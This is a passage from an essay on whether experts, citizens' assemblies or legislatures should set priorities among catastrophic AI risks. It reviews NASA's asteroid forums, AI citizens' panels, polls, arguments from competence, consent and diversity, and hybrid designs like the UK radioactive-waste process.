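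In the first session, 88% of participants wanted a space telescope to look for asteroids, rather than more ground telescopes or no change. Participants at some tables debated whether it was worth several hundred million dollars, but they were not pressed on this. Tomblin and colleagues concluded that future forums would need more explicit questions about cost.

The second session covered what to do about an asteroid on its way to Earth. Participants could choose one or more responses, including preparing people on the ground, ramming the asteroid with a spacecraft, using a nuclear explosion, or doing nothing. The organisers then changed details such as the chance of impact and asked them to vote again:

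| Scale and timing of impact | Chance of impact | Chose a nuclear explosion | Chose no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional, in 4 years | 75% | 57% | 4% |
| Regional, in 4 years | 25% | 41% | 6% |
| Continental, in 20 years | 50% | 73% | 2% |
| Continental, in 20 years | 10% | 41% | 21% |
| Global, in 20 years | 10% | 70% | 6% |
| Global, in 20 years | 50% | 75% | 6% |

Participants took probability into account for the continental impact. When the chance fell from 50% to 10%, support for a nuclear explosion dropped by 32 percentage points and a fifth of participants chose to do nothing. They also took scale into account. At the same 10% chance, far fewer people chose to do nothing about a global disaster than about a continental one, though different halves of the participants considered the two scenarios.

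For the global disaster, a fivefold change in probability made almost no difference. That might be probability neglect, but it could also be sound reasoning, because a 10% chance of a worldwide disaster already justifies a very large effort. The briefing also said a nuclear explosion might be the only response that would work on the largest asteroids. No scenario had a chance of impact below 10%, so the forums did not show how lay people would respond to a 0.3% chance. They also did not show how lay people would choose between experts who disagreed.

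Tomblin and colleagues found that, in their written reasons, participants mentioned probabilities mostly to justify trying several methods at once, and did not calculate with them. One wrote, "Even a 10% probability is significant." But participants did well at identifying problems. They raised 18 kinds of concern that were not in the briefing, such as what would happen if a rocket carrying a nuclear device failed at launch.

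In the third session, participants advised NASA on a planned mission to bring an asteroid, or part of one, into orbit around the Moon. Under option A, a spacecraft would capture a whole small asteroid. Under option B, it would pick up a boulder from a larger one. Participants preferred option B by 76% to 24%, partly because they thought it would teach NASA more about defending the Earth. Support for option B was 91% in Boston and 62% in Phoenix.

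NASA's leaders saw a summary of these votes before they chose option B, although public opinion was not one of the formal criteria. In *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, NASA's planetary defence officer, Lindley Johnson, recalls that the agency was struggling to decide and that public support may have been decisive. He had expected the public to prefer option B. His testimony of influence is unusually direct, but he was involved in the forums and was speaking eight years later. NASA cancelled the Asteroid Initiative in 2017 and did not repeat the exercise.

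NASA's team also had participants discuss how to capture an asteroid, but not whether the mission was worthwhile. Participants never compared asteroids with pandemics or any other danger, so the forums tested how lay people think about a catastrophe but not how they would rank it against others.

### Ranking statements about AI

The exercise that came closest to a public ranking of AI risks took place in June 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit, recruited 1,000 people who matched the US population on age, sex, income and region. Participants were asked what mattered most to them in keeping the public safe from AI, and answered by repeatedly choosing between two statements. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that the organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants added the other 44, including the five that ranked highest.

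The top statement was that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". The organisers then sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance came first, followed by misuse. "Advanced AI", which covers systems that take over or develop survival instincts, came sixth overall and third among the categories about specific risks, behind misuse and unreliable performance.

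Catastrophic risk was on the agenda and did fairly well, but the ranking is hard to interpret. Somebody who prefers the statement that AI should help people and not hurt them to one about AI taking over may still think a takeover is likely and would do great harm. The misuse category also put biological weapons together with scams and false information, so its average score is weak evidence of how much people worried about mass death. The organisers removed statements that they could not act on, such as one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all, so anyone who thought the risk was high enough to stop development could not vote for stopping.

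Participants received no briefing and did not discuss the statements, so this was closer to an opinion poll than to deliberation. Six of them later attended a roundtable with OpenAI, which had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. One participant worried that AI would weaken people's ability to think for themselves, as satellite navigation had weakened their sense of direction. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed better evaluation and pointed to work it was already doing, but did not commit to any specific change.

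OpenAI also funded *Recursive Public*, a 2023 pilot in which about 1,000 people proposed priorities for AI governance and voted on each other's suggestions. At least 70% of voters agreed on 307 of the 389 statements in the agenda-setting exercise (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023). Voters could agree with every statement, so this consensus doesn't show how they would rank the priorities. There was no such consensus on a narrower question about whether AI should adapt its answers to local laws and culture. The participants were volunteers, and about half of those in the main international group worked in or around AI. Malay Mail (2024) reported that OpenAI was setting up a team to continue its work on public input.

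The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes another 2023 project, which asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Anthropic trained a model on the result. The public therefore directly influenced how one model behaved, but the participants did not choose which risks to address first.

### Panels that deliberated on AI

Since 2023, several groups of lay people have had time to study AI before reaching conclusions. Four of them had broad enough topics to consider the most capable systems:

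| Panel | Members | Time for learning | Who chose the topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 people from England | About a week | Mostly the organisers of events it attended |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people | Three weekends | Organisers and members |
| Industry forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Briefing and online sessions | Stanford and the companies |
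| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40 people | Four days | Members |

The People's Panel met in November 2023, during the UK government's AI Safety Summit, which focused on frontier AI. Its members questioned experts and went to talks at the AI Fringe, a separate series of events meant to widen the discussion beyond frontier AI safety. They did not attend the summit, but they watched a recording of its closing session, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). So they had heard about catastrophic risk from the government, while the events around them drew attention to other subjects, such as the future of work.

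*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists the panel's recommendations, the first of which is a global governing body for AI that includes citizens. Such a body could deal with catastrophic risks, but the panel did not rank those risks against others. The panel also had no formal role in the summit, and the governments there were finishing their discussions while it was still deliberating.

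Belgium's government convened its panel while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. The 60 members, chosen by lot, met over three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss what role AI should play in the EU. They produced messages for policymakers, not a ranking of risks. They had limited influence on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, because negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023 and the European Parliament approved it in March, before the panel finished.

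The Stanford forum, held in November 2025, was much larger and used James Fishkin's deliberative polling method. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the companies involved. Outside academics and nonprofits checked the briefing material for balance.

Participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to those uses if the agent had to protect privacy or ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them. The companies welcomed the findings, and Cohere linked them to its existing work on security and privacy. However, a company can approve of such advice without changing its plans.

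Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the forum's guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. These are sensible questions for companies that sell agents, but they cover a mistaken payment and not an agent that escapes human control. They also leave participants little room to say that companies should not build certain agents. The sponsors and researchers had largely left out catastrophic risk before deliberation began.

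In a better-controlled study in October 2025, 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado deliberated about AI regulation, and the researchers compared them with control groups that did not take part. But Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions, for example about jobs and housing, and not generative AI. A 24-member Irish citizens' jury in late 2024 had an even narrower topic, AI in healthcare, and called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

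### The Swiss assembly

The Swiss assembly is the most informative case, because its members chose the issues themselves and a survey had recorded public concerns beforehand. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered the survey. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them, using targets for age, sex, education and political views.

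EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 81% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, and 77% about being unable to tell real information from AI-generated content. More respondents feared that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable (63%) than feared its effects on jobs (59%). When respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of the choices, and preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9%.

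The assembly's priorities were quite different. Members identified eight groups of issues and reduced them to five: the role of the state, education and access, work, the origin of AI-generated content, and responsible use. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, and a task force against cybercrime. None dealt specifically with mass casualties or loss of control. In the report's preamble, members asked for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself, under the motto "good servant, bad master", but they made no specific proposal for this.

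The speakers may have influenced this result. The opening talk, by an EPFL professor, covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Two members of parliament then discussed governance, data security, regulation and digital sovereignty (a country's control over its own technology). The published programme includes no session on catastrophic risk. Members who arrived worried about uncontrollable AI may have heard little to help them turn that worry into a policy.

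The task may also have mattered, because members had to write proposals for Swiss society and policymakers, which is easier to do for job training than for a dangerous model built in California. Or they may have considered catastrophic risk and decided that it was less urgent. They reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start, but the published results don't distinguish between these explanations. The comparison with the survey is also imperfect, because the 40 members were a small, self-selected part of the 734 respondents.

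Participants rated EPFL, the host, 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. Even so, in one proposal they called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example recipient. Members could have reached this reasonable policy anywhere, but if a trade union or a campaign group had hosted the assembly, they might have named a different recipient.

The assembly set priorities among issues but did not rank risks by probability or severity. Its influence on policy is not yet clear. EPFL and a private foundation paid for it, and the organisers presented the proposals as a basis for further debate, so the Swiss authorities are free to ignore them.

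### Plans and meetings in 2026

In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on how the country should respond to AI. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the assembly would also cover digitalisation and other technology, so it would have to divide its time between catastrophic risk and subjects such as schools, hospitals and jobs. Ireland's earlier assemblies led to referendums on specific questions, but this assembly's subject would be much broader.

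A spring event at the University of Edinburgh was also described as an assembly, but it lasted one day and its 99 participants were stakeholders. The university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes their recommendations on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes much further, calling for a global assembly independent of governments and AI companies.

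### What polls show without deliberation

Pollsters have asked about catastrophic AI risk more directly than the panels have. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not put AI in their top two.

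This looks like the opposite of the shock experiment, in which a frightening outcome affected people strongly even at a 1% chance. Here people call the worst possible outcome likely but give it little priority. They may expect it to happen long after they are dead, or think that voting can't prevent it. Some may also have said "likely" without believing it strongly enough to affect their other views.

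AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The question mentioned no drawbacks, which made an off switch hard to object to. A panel could ask whether one would work, what it would cost and who would control it, and support might then fall or become firmer. In Switzerland, the survey found widespread concern about uncontrollable AI, but four days of deliberation produced no specific proposal about it. Learning may have reduced that concern, or the programme may have passed over it. To find out which, organisers would need to brief a panel on catastrophic risk, ask the same questions before and after, and compare the answers with those of people who did not take part.

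## Arguments about who is entitled to set the priorities

No government has to follow the Swiss assembly's proposals or the Delphi panel's severity ratings. Whether to give such bodies more power depends on how good their judgement is, but also on who has the right to decide about dangers that other people will face.

In 1990, Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three reasons for involving the public in decisions about risk. His normative reason is that leaving these decisions to experts is incompatible with democracy. His substantive reason is that lay people's judgements about risk are as sound as experts', and sometimes sounder. His instrumental reason is that public involvement makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. The National Academies guide to risk controversies later used the same three reasons to defend deliberation.

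The argument from consent develops the normative reason for lay participation, and the argument from diversity develops the substantive one. Supporters of the argument from competence oppose both. They deny that lay judgements are as sound as expert ones, and they think accuracy matters more than participation when the stakes are this high.

The instrumental argument for holding a citizens' assembly, that people will more readily accept its decisions, can't show who is entitled to decide. If people would accept a minister's decision just as readily, the argument gives no reason to hold the assembly. It also depends on people having heard of the assembly. Lafont and Urbinati, in *Why Citizens’ Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, agree that the wider public has largely ignored the EU's citizens' panels, and attribute this to the panels giving everyone else nothing to do.

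A sponsor may also want to appear to have public consent. Claudia Chwalisz, who promotes citizens' assemblies, asks in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* whether deliberation commissioned by AI companies can ever provide oversight of them or only helps them look legitimate. The companies choose the questions and don't have to follow the answers.

### The argument from competence

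1. Which AI risks should come first depends on facts that few people understand.
2. A mistake could kill many people and be impossible to undo.
3. Experts are more likely than other people to get the facts right.
4. When mistakes are this costly, the people most likely to be right should decide.

Therefore, experts should set the priorities.

Priorities depend on difficult facts, but also on how much different harms matter. A virologist may know how a pathogen spreads but have no special insight into how many cases of ruin by fraud are as bad as one death.

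*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) makes a similar objection to existential risk studies, the study of human extinction and other global catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp, who worked in the field at Oxford and Cambridge, describe its most influential school as a "techno-utopian approach" that combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, including the well-being of extra people who could come to exist. Strong longtermists think effects on the far future should decide many of today's choices. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond present human biology.

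These beliefs can affect an estimate before anyone looks at the evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By this definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair life without major technological progress would still be an existential catastrophe. An expert's estimate of the chance of "existential catastrophe" may therefore include futures that many people would welcome.

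The weight given to future people can also determine a ranking. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future. If their lives count as much as ours, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives, more than everyone alive today. If only people alive today count, the same reduction is worth about 8,000 lives. No experiment on an AI model can show which way of counting is right. Philosophers also disagree, and in one survey only 23.6% identified as consequentialists, the broad group that includes utilitarians.

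Experts could try to keep their values out of risk analysis. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying how likely catastrophes are separately from the ethics of which futures are best, but they accept that the analysis will always be partly subjective. The Delphi panel's severity scale, for example, was partly subjective.

Experts may also get the facts wrong, because they may share blind spots or interests. Cremer and Kemp complain that most existential risk researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area and depend on a few very rich donors. (Most of the Delphi panel also lived in North America or Europe.) Cremer, in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, adds that some senior scholars tried to stop the paper's publication for fear of offending funders. Several funders replied in public that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and some offered to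 pay for more of it. The fear may have been unfounded, but errors can still go uncorrected if it keeps experts quiet.

Other readers thought the paper covered too much and ignored counterarguments, such as the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. The authors answered that they wanted to list open questions, not settle them. One reader also objected that the paper did not mention how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. This is a weakness of assemblies, because living people could vote to pass their risks on to future generations. But future people don't choose the experts either, so the objection supports expert rule only if experts represent them better than assemblies do.

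Someone also has to decide who counts as an expert. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* discusses Dorothy Nelkin's research on disputes over a nuclear plant in New York state and a runway at Boston's airport. Nelkin found that people mostly trusted whichever experts supported their side, and that disagreement among the experts increased political activity. Fiorino concludes that what counts as a technical consensus is a political question. The gap between LEAP and the Delphi study raises the same problem for AI, because a government that promised to follow the experts would still have to choose a panel.

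Being right more often would not by itself entitle experts to be in charge. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. The philosopher Jason Brennan tries to justify that inference by arguing that people have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high. For example, a defendant could fairly object to a jury that ignored the evidence, even if the court had selected its members properly. This is a good reason to require a minimum level of competence, but courts do not replace juries with law professors, and a well-briefed assembly might also meet the minimum. The danger of an irreversible mistake is also a better argument for caution than for expert rule.

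Kemp himself wants experts involved. In a letter about catastrophic climate change, Kemp, Xu and colleagues recommend that scientists assess the risks and feed the results into public deliberation.

### The argument from consent

1. An AI disaster would harm many people who had no part in building or selling the system.
2. People exposed to a serious risk should have a say in whether others may run it.
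3. Millions of people can't study every risk, but an assembly chosen by lot can speak for them.

Therefore, an assembly should set the priorities.

A say in decisions about a risk has to mean an equal share in a joint decision, because if it meant a veto, one person could ground every flight that passes over their house. This raises the question of who should take part. A global catastrophe would also kill people in countries that have no AI companies and no influence over the countries that do, and a national assembly would leave most of them out.

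The philosopher Cristina Lafont disputes that an assembly can speak for everybody else. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) compares a mini-public to a mirror and a filter. A well-chosen sample mirrors public opinion on the first day. Its members then study and argue, which filters out opinions that don't survive scrutiny. This process is meant to change their views, but by the end they may think quite differently from the public and so no longer mirror it.

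Defenders of assemblies reply that other citizens would have changed their minds too if they had taken part. Lafont points out that the members who lost the final vote heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion, so outsiders cannot know which side they would have joined. Outsiders could read the materials and decide that the majority was right, but then they would be trusting their own judgement rather than the assembly's.

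Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls deference politically blind when people have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would have made on reflection. Ignorance of the subject does not make deference blind in this sense. By her test, a voter could sensibly accept a specialist's estimate of how well a model can hack. But the voter would need some reason to think the specialist shared their values before accepting the specialist's view that hacking matters more than unemployment.

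Lafont overstates the problem when an assembly's majority is large. If 80 of 100 fairly chosen members support a proposal, a citizen with no firm views can reasonably expect they would have been among the 80. She accepts a similar point about majority rule, that deference isn't blind if a person has reason to think it will usually give them what they want. Her objection remains strong for people in a lasting minority, who may know in advance that the majority does not share their values.

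Lafont and Urbinati also object that voters cannot remove the members of an assembly. Ancient Athens partly addressed this problem by making officials chosen by lot account for their conduct after their term and by letting citizens call a vote of no confidence during it. But such checks work best against incompetence or corruption, and a modern citizen is more likely to object to a decision that the members made honestly.

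Another reply is that an elected chamber could check the assembly. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) argues that everyone would then see a proposal, and could fight it, before it became law. Lafont and Urbinati ask which chamber would win if the two disagreed. The assembly is only an adviser if the elected chamber would win, but otherwise its unelected members could overrule representatives whom millions chose. Such a check makes deference less blind mostly by taking the final decision away from the assembly.

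They would prefer that campaigners collect signatures for a proposal and assemblies then review and improve it. The assemblies could rank proposals by importance or urgency and send them to a referendum or to a parliament, which would have to discuss them. An assembly would still help set priorities, but other citizens would start the process and a parliament or the voters would finish it.

### The argument from diversity

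Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who has called for a global assembly on frontier AI, argues that inclusive groups can also make better decisions than experts. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, quotes her argument at length before attacking it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can predict which problems a society will face, so nobody can pick the right experts in advance.
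2. Including everyone on equal terms brings in the widest range of ways of understanding a problem.
3. This range matters more to a group's success than the ability of its individual members.

Landemore argues that inclusive groups tend to make better decisions than smaller groups of experts. Where a society cannot include everyone, she prefers choosing representatives at random to electing them.

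To show that diversity matters more than ability, she uses a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. It concerns a set of options, one of which is the best, and a pool of problem solvers. From any option x, a solver either stays put or moves to another, and φ(x) is where that solver ends up. V(x) is the value of an option. The theorem has these conditions:

- All solvers agree on the value of every option, and no two options have the same value.
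- No solver ever makes things worse: V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x).
- A second attempt by the same solver achieves nothing more: φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- Every solver sometimes fails to reach the best option.
- From every other option, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- One solver has the best average result.
- Solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.
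- The pool contains unlimited copies of each solver.

Under these conditions, a large enough random group will outperform an equally large group of the best performers from a much larger random draw. A simplified version of Romaniega's example shows how this works:

| Starting option | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A |
| B | 0.50 | B | C |
| C | 0.75 | D | C |
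| D | 1.00 | D | D |

Solver 1 reaches an average value of 0.75 across the four starting points, and Solver 2 reaches 0.69. But Solver 1 gets stuck at B when it starts from A, and a hundred copies of Solver 1 would get stuck there too. When the two solvers work together, Solver 1 moves from A to B, Solver 2 moves from B to C, and Solver 1 moves from C to D.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson shows that the theorem was false as first stated, because it lacked the condition that no two options have the same value. Without that condition, a solver could move between equally good options and never improve. She argues that the corrected theorem is trivial. She imagines six solvers as the faces of a die. A random group chosen by 50 rolls will almost certainly include all six solvers, who together always succeed. The best 50 from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly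 be 50 copies of the best solver, who sometimes fails.

The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with many copies of one individual, whereas a panel of 50 AI experts has 50 different members. Romaniega points out that the theorem does not cover a case where Hong and Page suggested their result could help: an employer choosing between the top 20 scorers among 1,000 applicants and 20 applicants picked at random.

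Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which ten randomly chosen solvers beat the ten best from a pool of 6,840. Thompson reproduced the result, but groups she chose to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that randomness had produced the benefit. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the result, and that the dispute depends on what "diversity" means. His reply helps defend the simulation, but the theorem is still trivial.

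Landemore defends her argument by saying that it can serve as an ideal for judging real democracies, even if it does not describe how they work. But an ideal built on different assumptions could favour experts. Romaniega proves an opposite theorem, in which the abler group outperforms the diverse one, by changing the assumptions so that members can block each other and the diverse group is slightly less able.

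The theorem's conditions fit the search for a solution better than the estimation of a rare catastrophe. Solvers have to recognise an improvement. People can do this when somebody finds a flaw in a safety plan, but not when somebody proposes lowering a probability from 1% to 0.3%, because nobody can check which figure is closer to the truth. The change might make the estimate worse, a possibility the theorem's conditions exclude. The solvers must also agree on the value of every option, and people who set priorities often disagree about that.

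Page uses another result, the diversity prediction theorem, for numerical estimates:

(error of the group's average)<sup>2</sup> = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

More varied estimates reduce a group's error only if the individual errors are not also larger. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1%. Three experts say 0.5%, 1% and 3%, and their average of 1.5% is off by half a percentage point. Three lay people say 0%, 10% and 50%. Their estimates vary far more, but their average of 20% is off by 19 percentage points. These figures are invented and do not show what lay people usually say, but members of the public did forecast much less accurately than specialists in the 2022 tournament.

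Diversity is more useful for finding dangers that experts have missed. Lay people can add concerns to a list, as they did at NASA's asteroid forums, and specialists can then check whether each one is serious. This supports letting lay people help list AI risks, but not letting them help estimate how likely each risk is.

### The case for elected legislatures

Lafont and Urbinati's objections to assemblies also apply to expert panels. Priorities lead to laws people must obey and taxes they must pay, so the people who set them should answer to everyone else. Voters can remove legislators, but not panellists or assembly members. On this view, legislatures should set the priorities, with experts and assemblies as advisers.

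The philosopher Alexander Guerrero doubts that elections make politicians accountable. He argues that voters know too little to judge what their representatives do, which lets powerful interests capture those representatives, and that elections reward short-term thinking. He would replace the general legislature with many single-issue ones chosen by lot. Landemore takes a similar view in her book *Politics Without Politicians*, which proposes replacing elected leaders with ordinary people. Equality by Lot's *Review of Landemore’s Politics Without Politicians in The Guardian* (2026) welcomes the attention a national newspaper gave her proposal.

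Critics think Guerrero blames elections for faults that a better electoral system could fix. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* argues that voting for party lists would produce more parties, less polarisation and more attention to policy than the US system. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lottocracy* adds that Landa and Pevnick (2025) dispute Guerrero's claim that the failures are endemic.

Elections give politicians little incentive to prevent rare catastrophes, because a legislator who prevents one has no visible result to show voters. Politicians are also unlikely to lose many votes by neglecting the risk of an AI catastrophe, since most Americans who think AI is likely to cause human extinction still do not treat it as a top issue.

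Legislatures can also overreact. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines an offender who receives a light sentence and then commits a horrific crime. Opposition politicians demand harsher sentences for everyone, even if these would increase crime. Pettit would give the oversight of sentencing to a commission of experts, interested groups and ordinary citizens. A shocking AI incident could similarly lead a legislature to prioritise whichever danger was in the news. Lafont answers that a commission would only postpone the argument, because politicians can keep exploiting an issue until the public has settled its view. She thinks no amount of manipulation could bring back the death penalty in most of Europe, where public opinion has settled against it. But such a consensus can take decades to form, and AI risks may need to be addressed sooner.

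A legislature, like a national assembly, also fails to represent most of the people whom a global disaster would kill, because they cannot vote in the country that builds the system.

### A disagreement over a 1% risk

Suppose a company wants to release a model that would speed up medical research. A competent panel of experts estimates that the release would prevent 30,000 deaths over five years but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected toll of the disaster is 10,000 deaths (1% of a million), so the experts recommend release. A fairly chosen assembly of 100 people hears the same evidence and votes 65 to 35 that reducing the risk must come first.

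The majority may have voted this way because they think the true chance is 5%. If so, they disagree with the experts about a fact, and the experts' competence is a reason to prefer their estimate unless the members can point to something the experts missed, such as an easy way to steal the model. In that case the diversity argument has some force, and the experts should estimate again. The experts should also say whether their range of uncertainty includes 3%, because at that probability the expected deaths from the disaster would equal the deaths prevented.

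Alternatively, the majority may accept the 1% but think it wrong to expose strangers to a disaster on this scale, even for a larger expected benefit. In that case the experts have no special authority to overrule them, and the diversity argument does not apply because the two groups value the outcomes differently. The argument from consent favours the assembly, though 35 members heard the same evidence and disagreed, and nobody outside the assembly has had a say. A legislature could ask whether deaths in such a disaster should count more than three times as much as deaths from disease, the weight needed to reverse the experts' recommendation. Legislators who say yes should be ready to apply the same weight to other technologies or explain why AI is different.

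The company can release the model later, but it may not be able to recall every copy once the model is out, which is a reason to wait while the legislature decides. However, by the experts' figures, about 500 more people would die for each month of waiting.

Legislators could not tell from a vote of 65 to 35 whether the assembly had rejected the experts' probability or their values. The assembly would have to report separately the probability its members accepted and the weight they gave to the disaster. The experts would have to do the same, because their advice to release the model assumes that all deaths count equally.

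## Designs that combine experts and lay people, and how they performed

Hybrid designs give experts and lay people separate but connected tasks in the same decision, which makes it easier to tell disputes about facts from disputes about values. Public bodies have tried them for decisions about radioactive waste, fertility treatment and landfill sites.

### Three ways to combine the methods

In a **sequential** design, one group's results become the next group's starting point. Experts might estimate the harm from five AI risks, and a citizens' panel might then decide how much weight each kind of harm deserves. This keeps estimating harm separate from weighing it, but the second group can inherit the first group's mistakes. For example, if the experts leave out a risk, the citizens may never hear of it.

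In a **parallel** design, experts and lay people work at the same time and somebody combines their findings. Neither group can steer the other, but the organisers need to agree beforehand how to combine the findings. The three strands of work around GM Nation? had no such agreement.

In a design based on **repeated exchange**, citizens can ask for a missing estimate, experts can supply it, and both can then revise their views. This gives the best chance of catching mistakes, but it takes the longest.

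### The analytic-deliberative model

The US National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) makes the most influential case for repeated exchange. It distinguishes analysis, which applies the methods of an expert field such as statistics or law, from deliberation, in which people exchange views, weigh evidence and try to persuade each other. Agencies had usually asked scientists to analyse a risk and left deliberation until afterwards. The council wanted analysis and deliberation at every stage, starting with the choice of question.

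One reason is that deliberation also improves the analysis. The National Academies point out that scientists already deliberate when they review each other's papers. Residents may also know things that analysts don't. Another reason is that analysts can answer the wrong question. An accurate estimate of cancer deaths near a factory is of limited use if the people living there are worried about asthma.

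The council accepted that agencies had legitimate concerns about cost, and the National Academies advised agencies to match the process to the decision. There was little evidence for the model. Many of the council's own examples had never been carefully evaluated, and the National Academies acknowledged that the parts of the process had no clear definition of success.

### Renn's three steps

The German sociologist Ortwin Renn and his colleagues developed a more definite, sequential procedure. Renn, Webler and colleagues (1993), in *Public participation in decision making*, divide the work among three groups:

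1. Stakeholders, such as companies and environmental groups, say what matters to them. Organisers combine their concerns into a "value tree", which branches from broad aims such as health into specific criteria.
2. Experts estimate how each option would perform on each criterion. They can do this in a Group Delphi, a two-day meeting where they score the options and discuss their differences. The organisers record the reasons for any disagreement that remains.
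3. Citizens, ideally chosen at random, study the estimates, weigh the criteria and recommend an option.

Stakeholders choose the criteria because they have already thought hard about the issue, and citizens make the final comparison because they will live with the consequences. The philosophers Rippe and Schaber explain that the procedure is meant to be competent and fair. Its weak point is the value tree, because people without an organisation to speak for them may not get their concerns onto it.

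Agencies may also dislike the results. Renn acknowledges in *Citizen Panels for Hazard Management* that citizens worried about their health may recommend expensive programmes that reduce risk only slightly.

### Deliberative mapping

British researchers developed deliberative mapping in the early 2000s and tried it on the shortage of donor kidneys. Specialists and citizens' panels assess the same options but choose their own criteria, scores and weights. Specialists score each option twice, once under optimistic assumptions and once under pessimistic ones. The two groups also meet so that citizens can question specialists.

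Organisers see where the groups agree and disagree instead of getting a single ranking. They can then replace one group's weights with the other's. If the two rankings now match, the groups disagreed about values. If the rankings still differ, the groups scored the options differently, and more evidence might help. The Carnegie Mellon method also separates facts from weights, but its participants all use the same expert estimates.

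### Radioactive waste in the UK

By the late 1990s, the UK had tried and failed for more than two decades to find a place for its most radioactive waste. Local protests stopped test drilling, and unions and Greenpeace helped to end dumping at sea. In 1997 the government rejected plans for an underground laboratory near Sellafield, the country's largest nuclear site. Ministers appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) in 2003 to start again. CoRWM describes its work in *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006).

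Ministers asked CoRWM which option, or combination of options, would protect people and the environment and inspire public confidence. The committee was not to pick a site or decide whether the UK should build new reactors. Participants kept raising new reactors anyway, and CoRWM replied that any waste from them would need its own public assessment.

CoRWM first piloted deliberative mapping, then designed its own process, which combined Renn's ideas with repeated exchange. Four citizens' panels of 12 to 16 people met three times. Recruiters left out nuclear workers and members of anti-nuclear groups. Each panel spent most of a day questioning four or five specialists with differing views. Stakeholders met separately, 1,305 school students took part in a project, and 568 groups used a discussion guide. In all, about 5,000 people contributed.

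About 70 specialists sat on panels that helped score 14 options, including several kinds of storage and burial. They used 27 criteria, which CoRWM had revised after public comments and grouped under 11 headings. Citizens and stakeholders said how much the criteria mattered, and the committee's members set the final weights.

The members used **swing weighting**, in which a weight depends both on how much a criterion matters and on how far the options differ. Price matters to most car buyers, for example, but it should carry no weight in choosing between cars that cost the same. The table gives CoRWM's weights for high-level waste, along with those from a test meant to reflect the views of environmental groups:

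| Criterion | CoRWM's weight | Environmental groups' test |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety, first 300 years | 23.3% | 15.6% |
| Security | 23.3% | 15.6% |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0% | 10.7% |
| Flexibility | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Worker safety | 7.7% | 5.2% |
| Environment | 7.1% | 15.6% |
| Ease of implementation | 4.0% | 10.7% |
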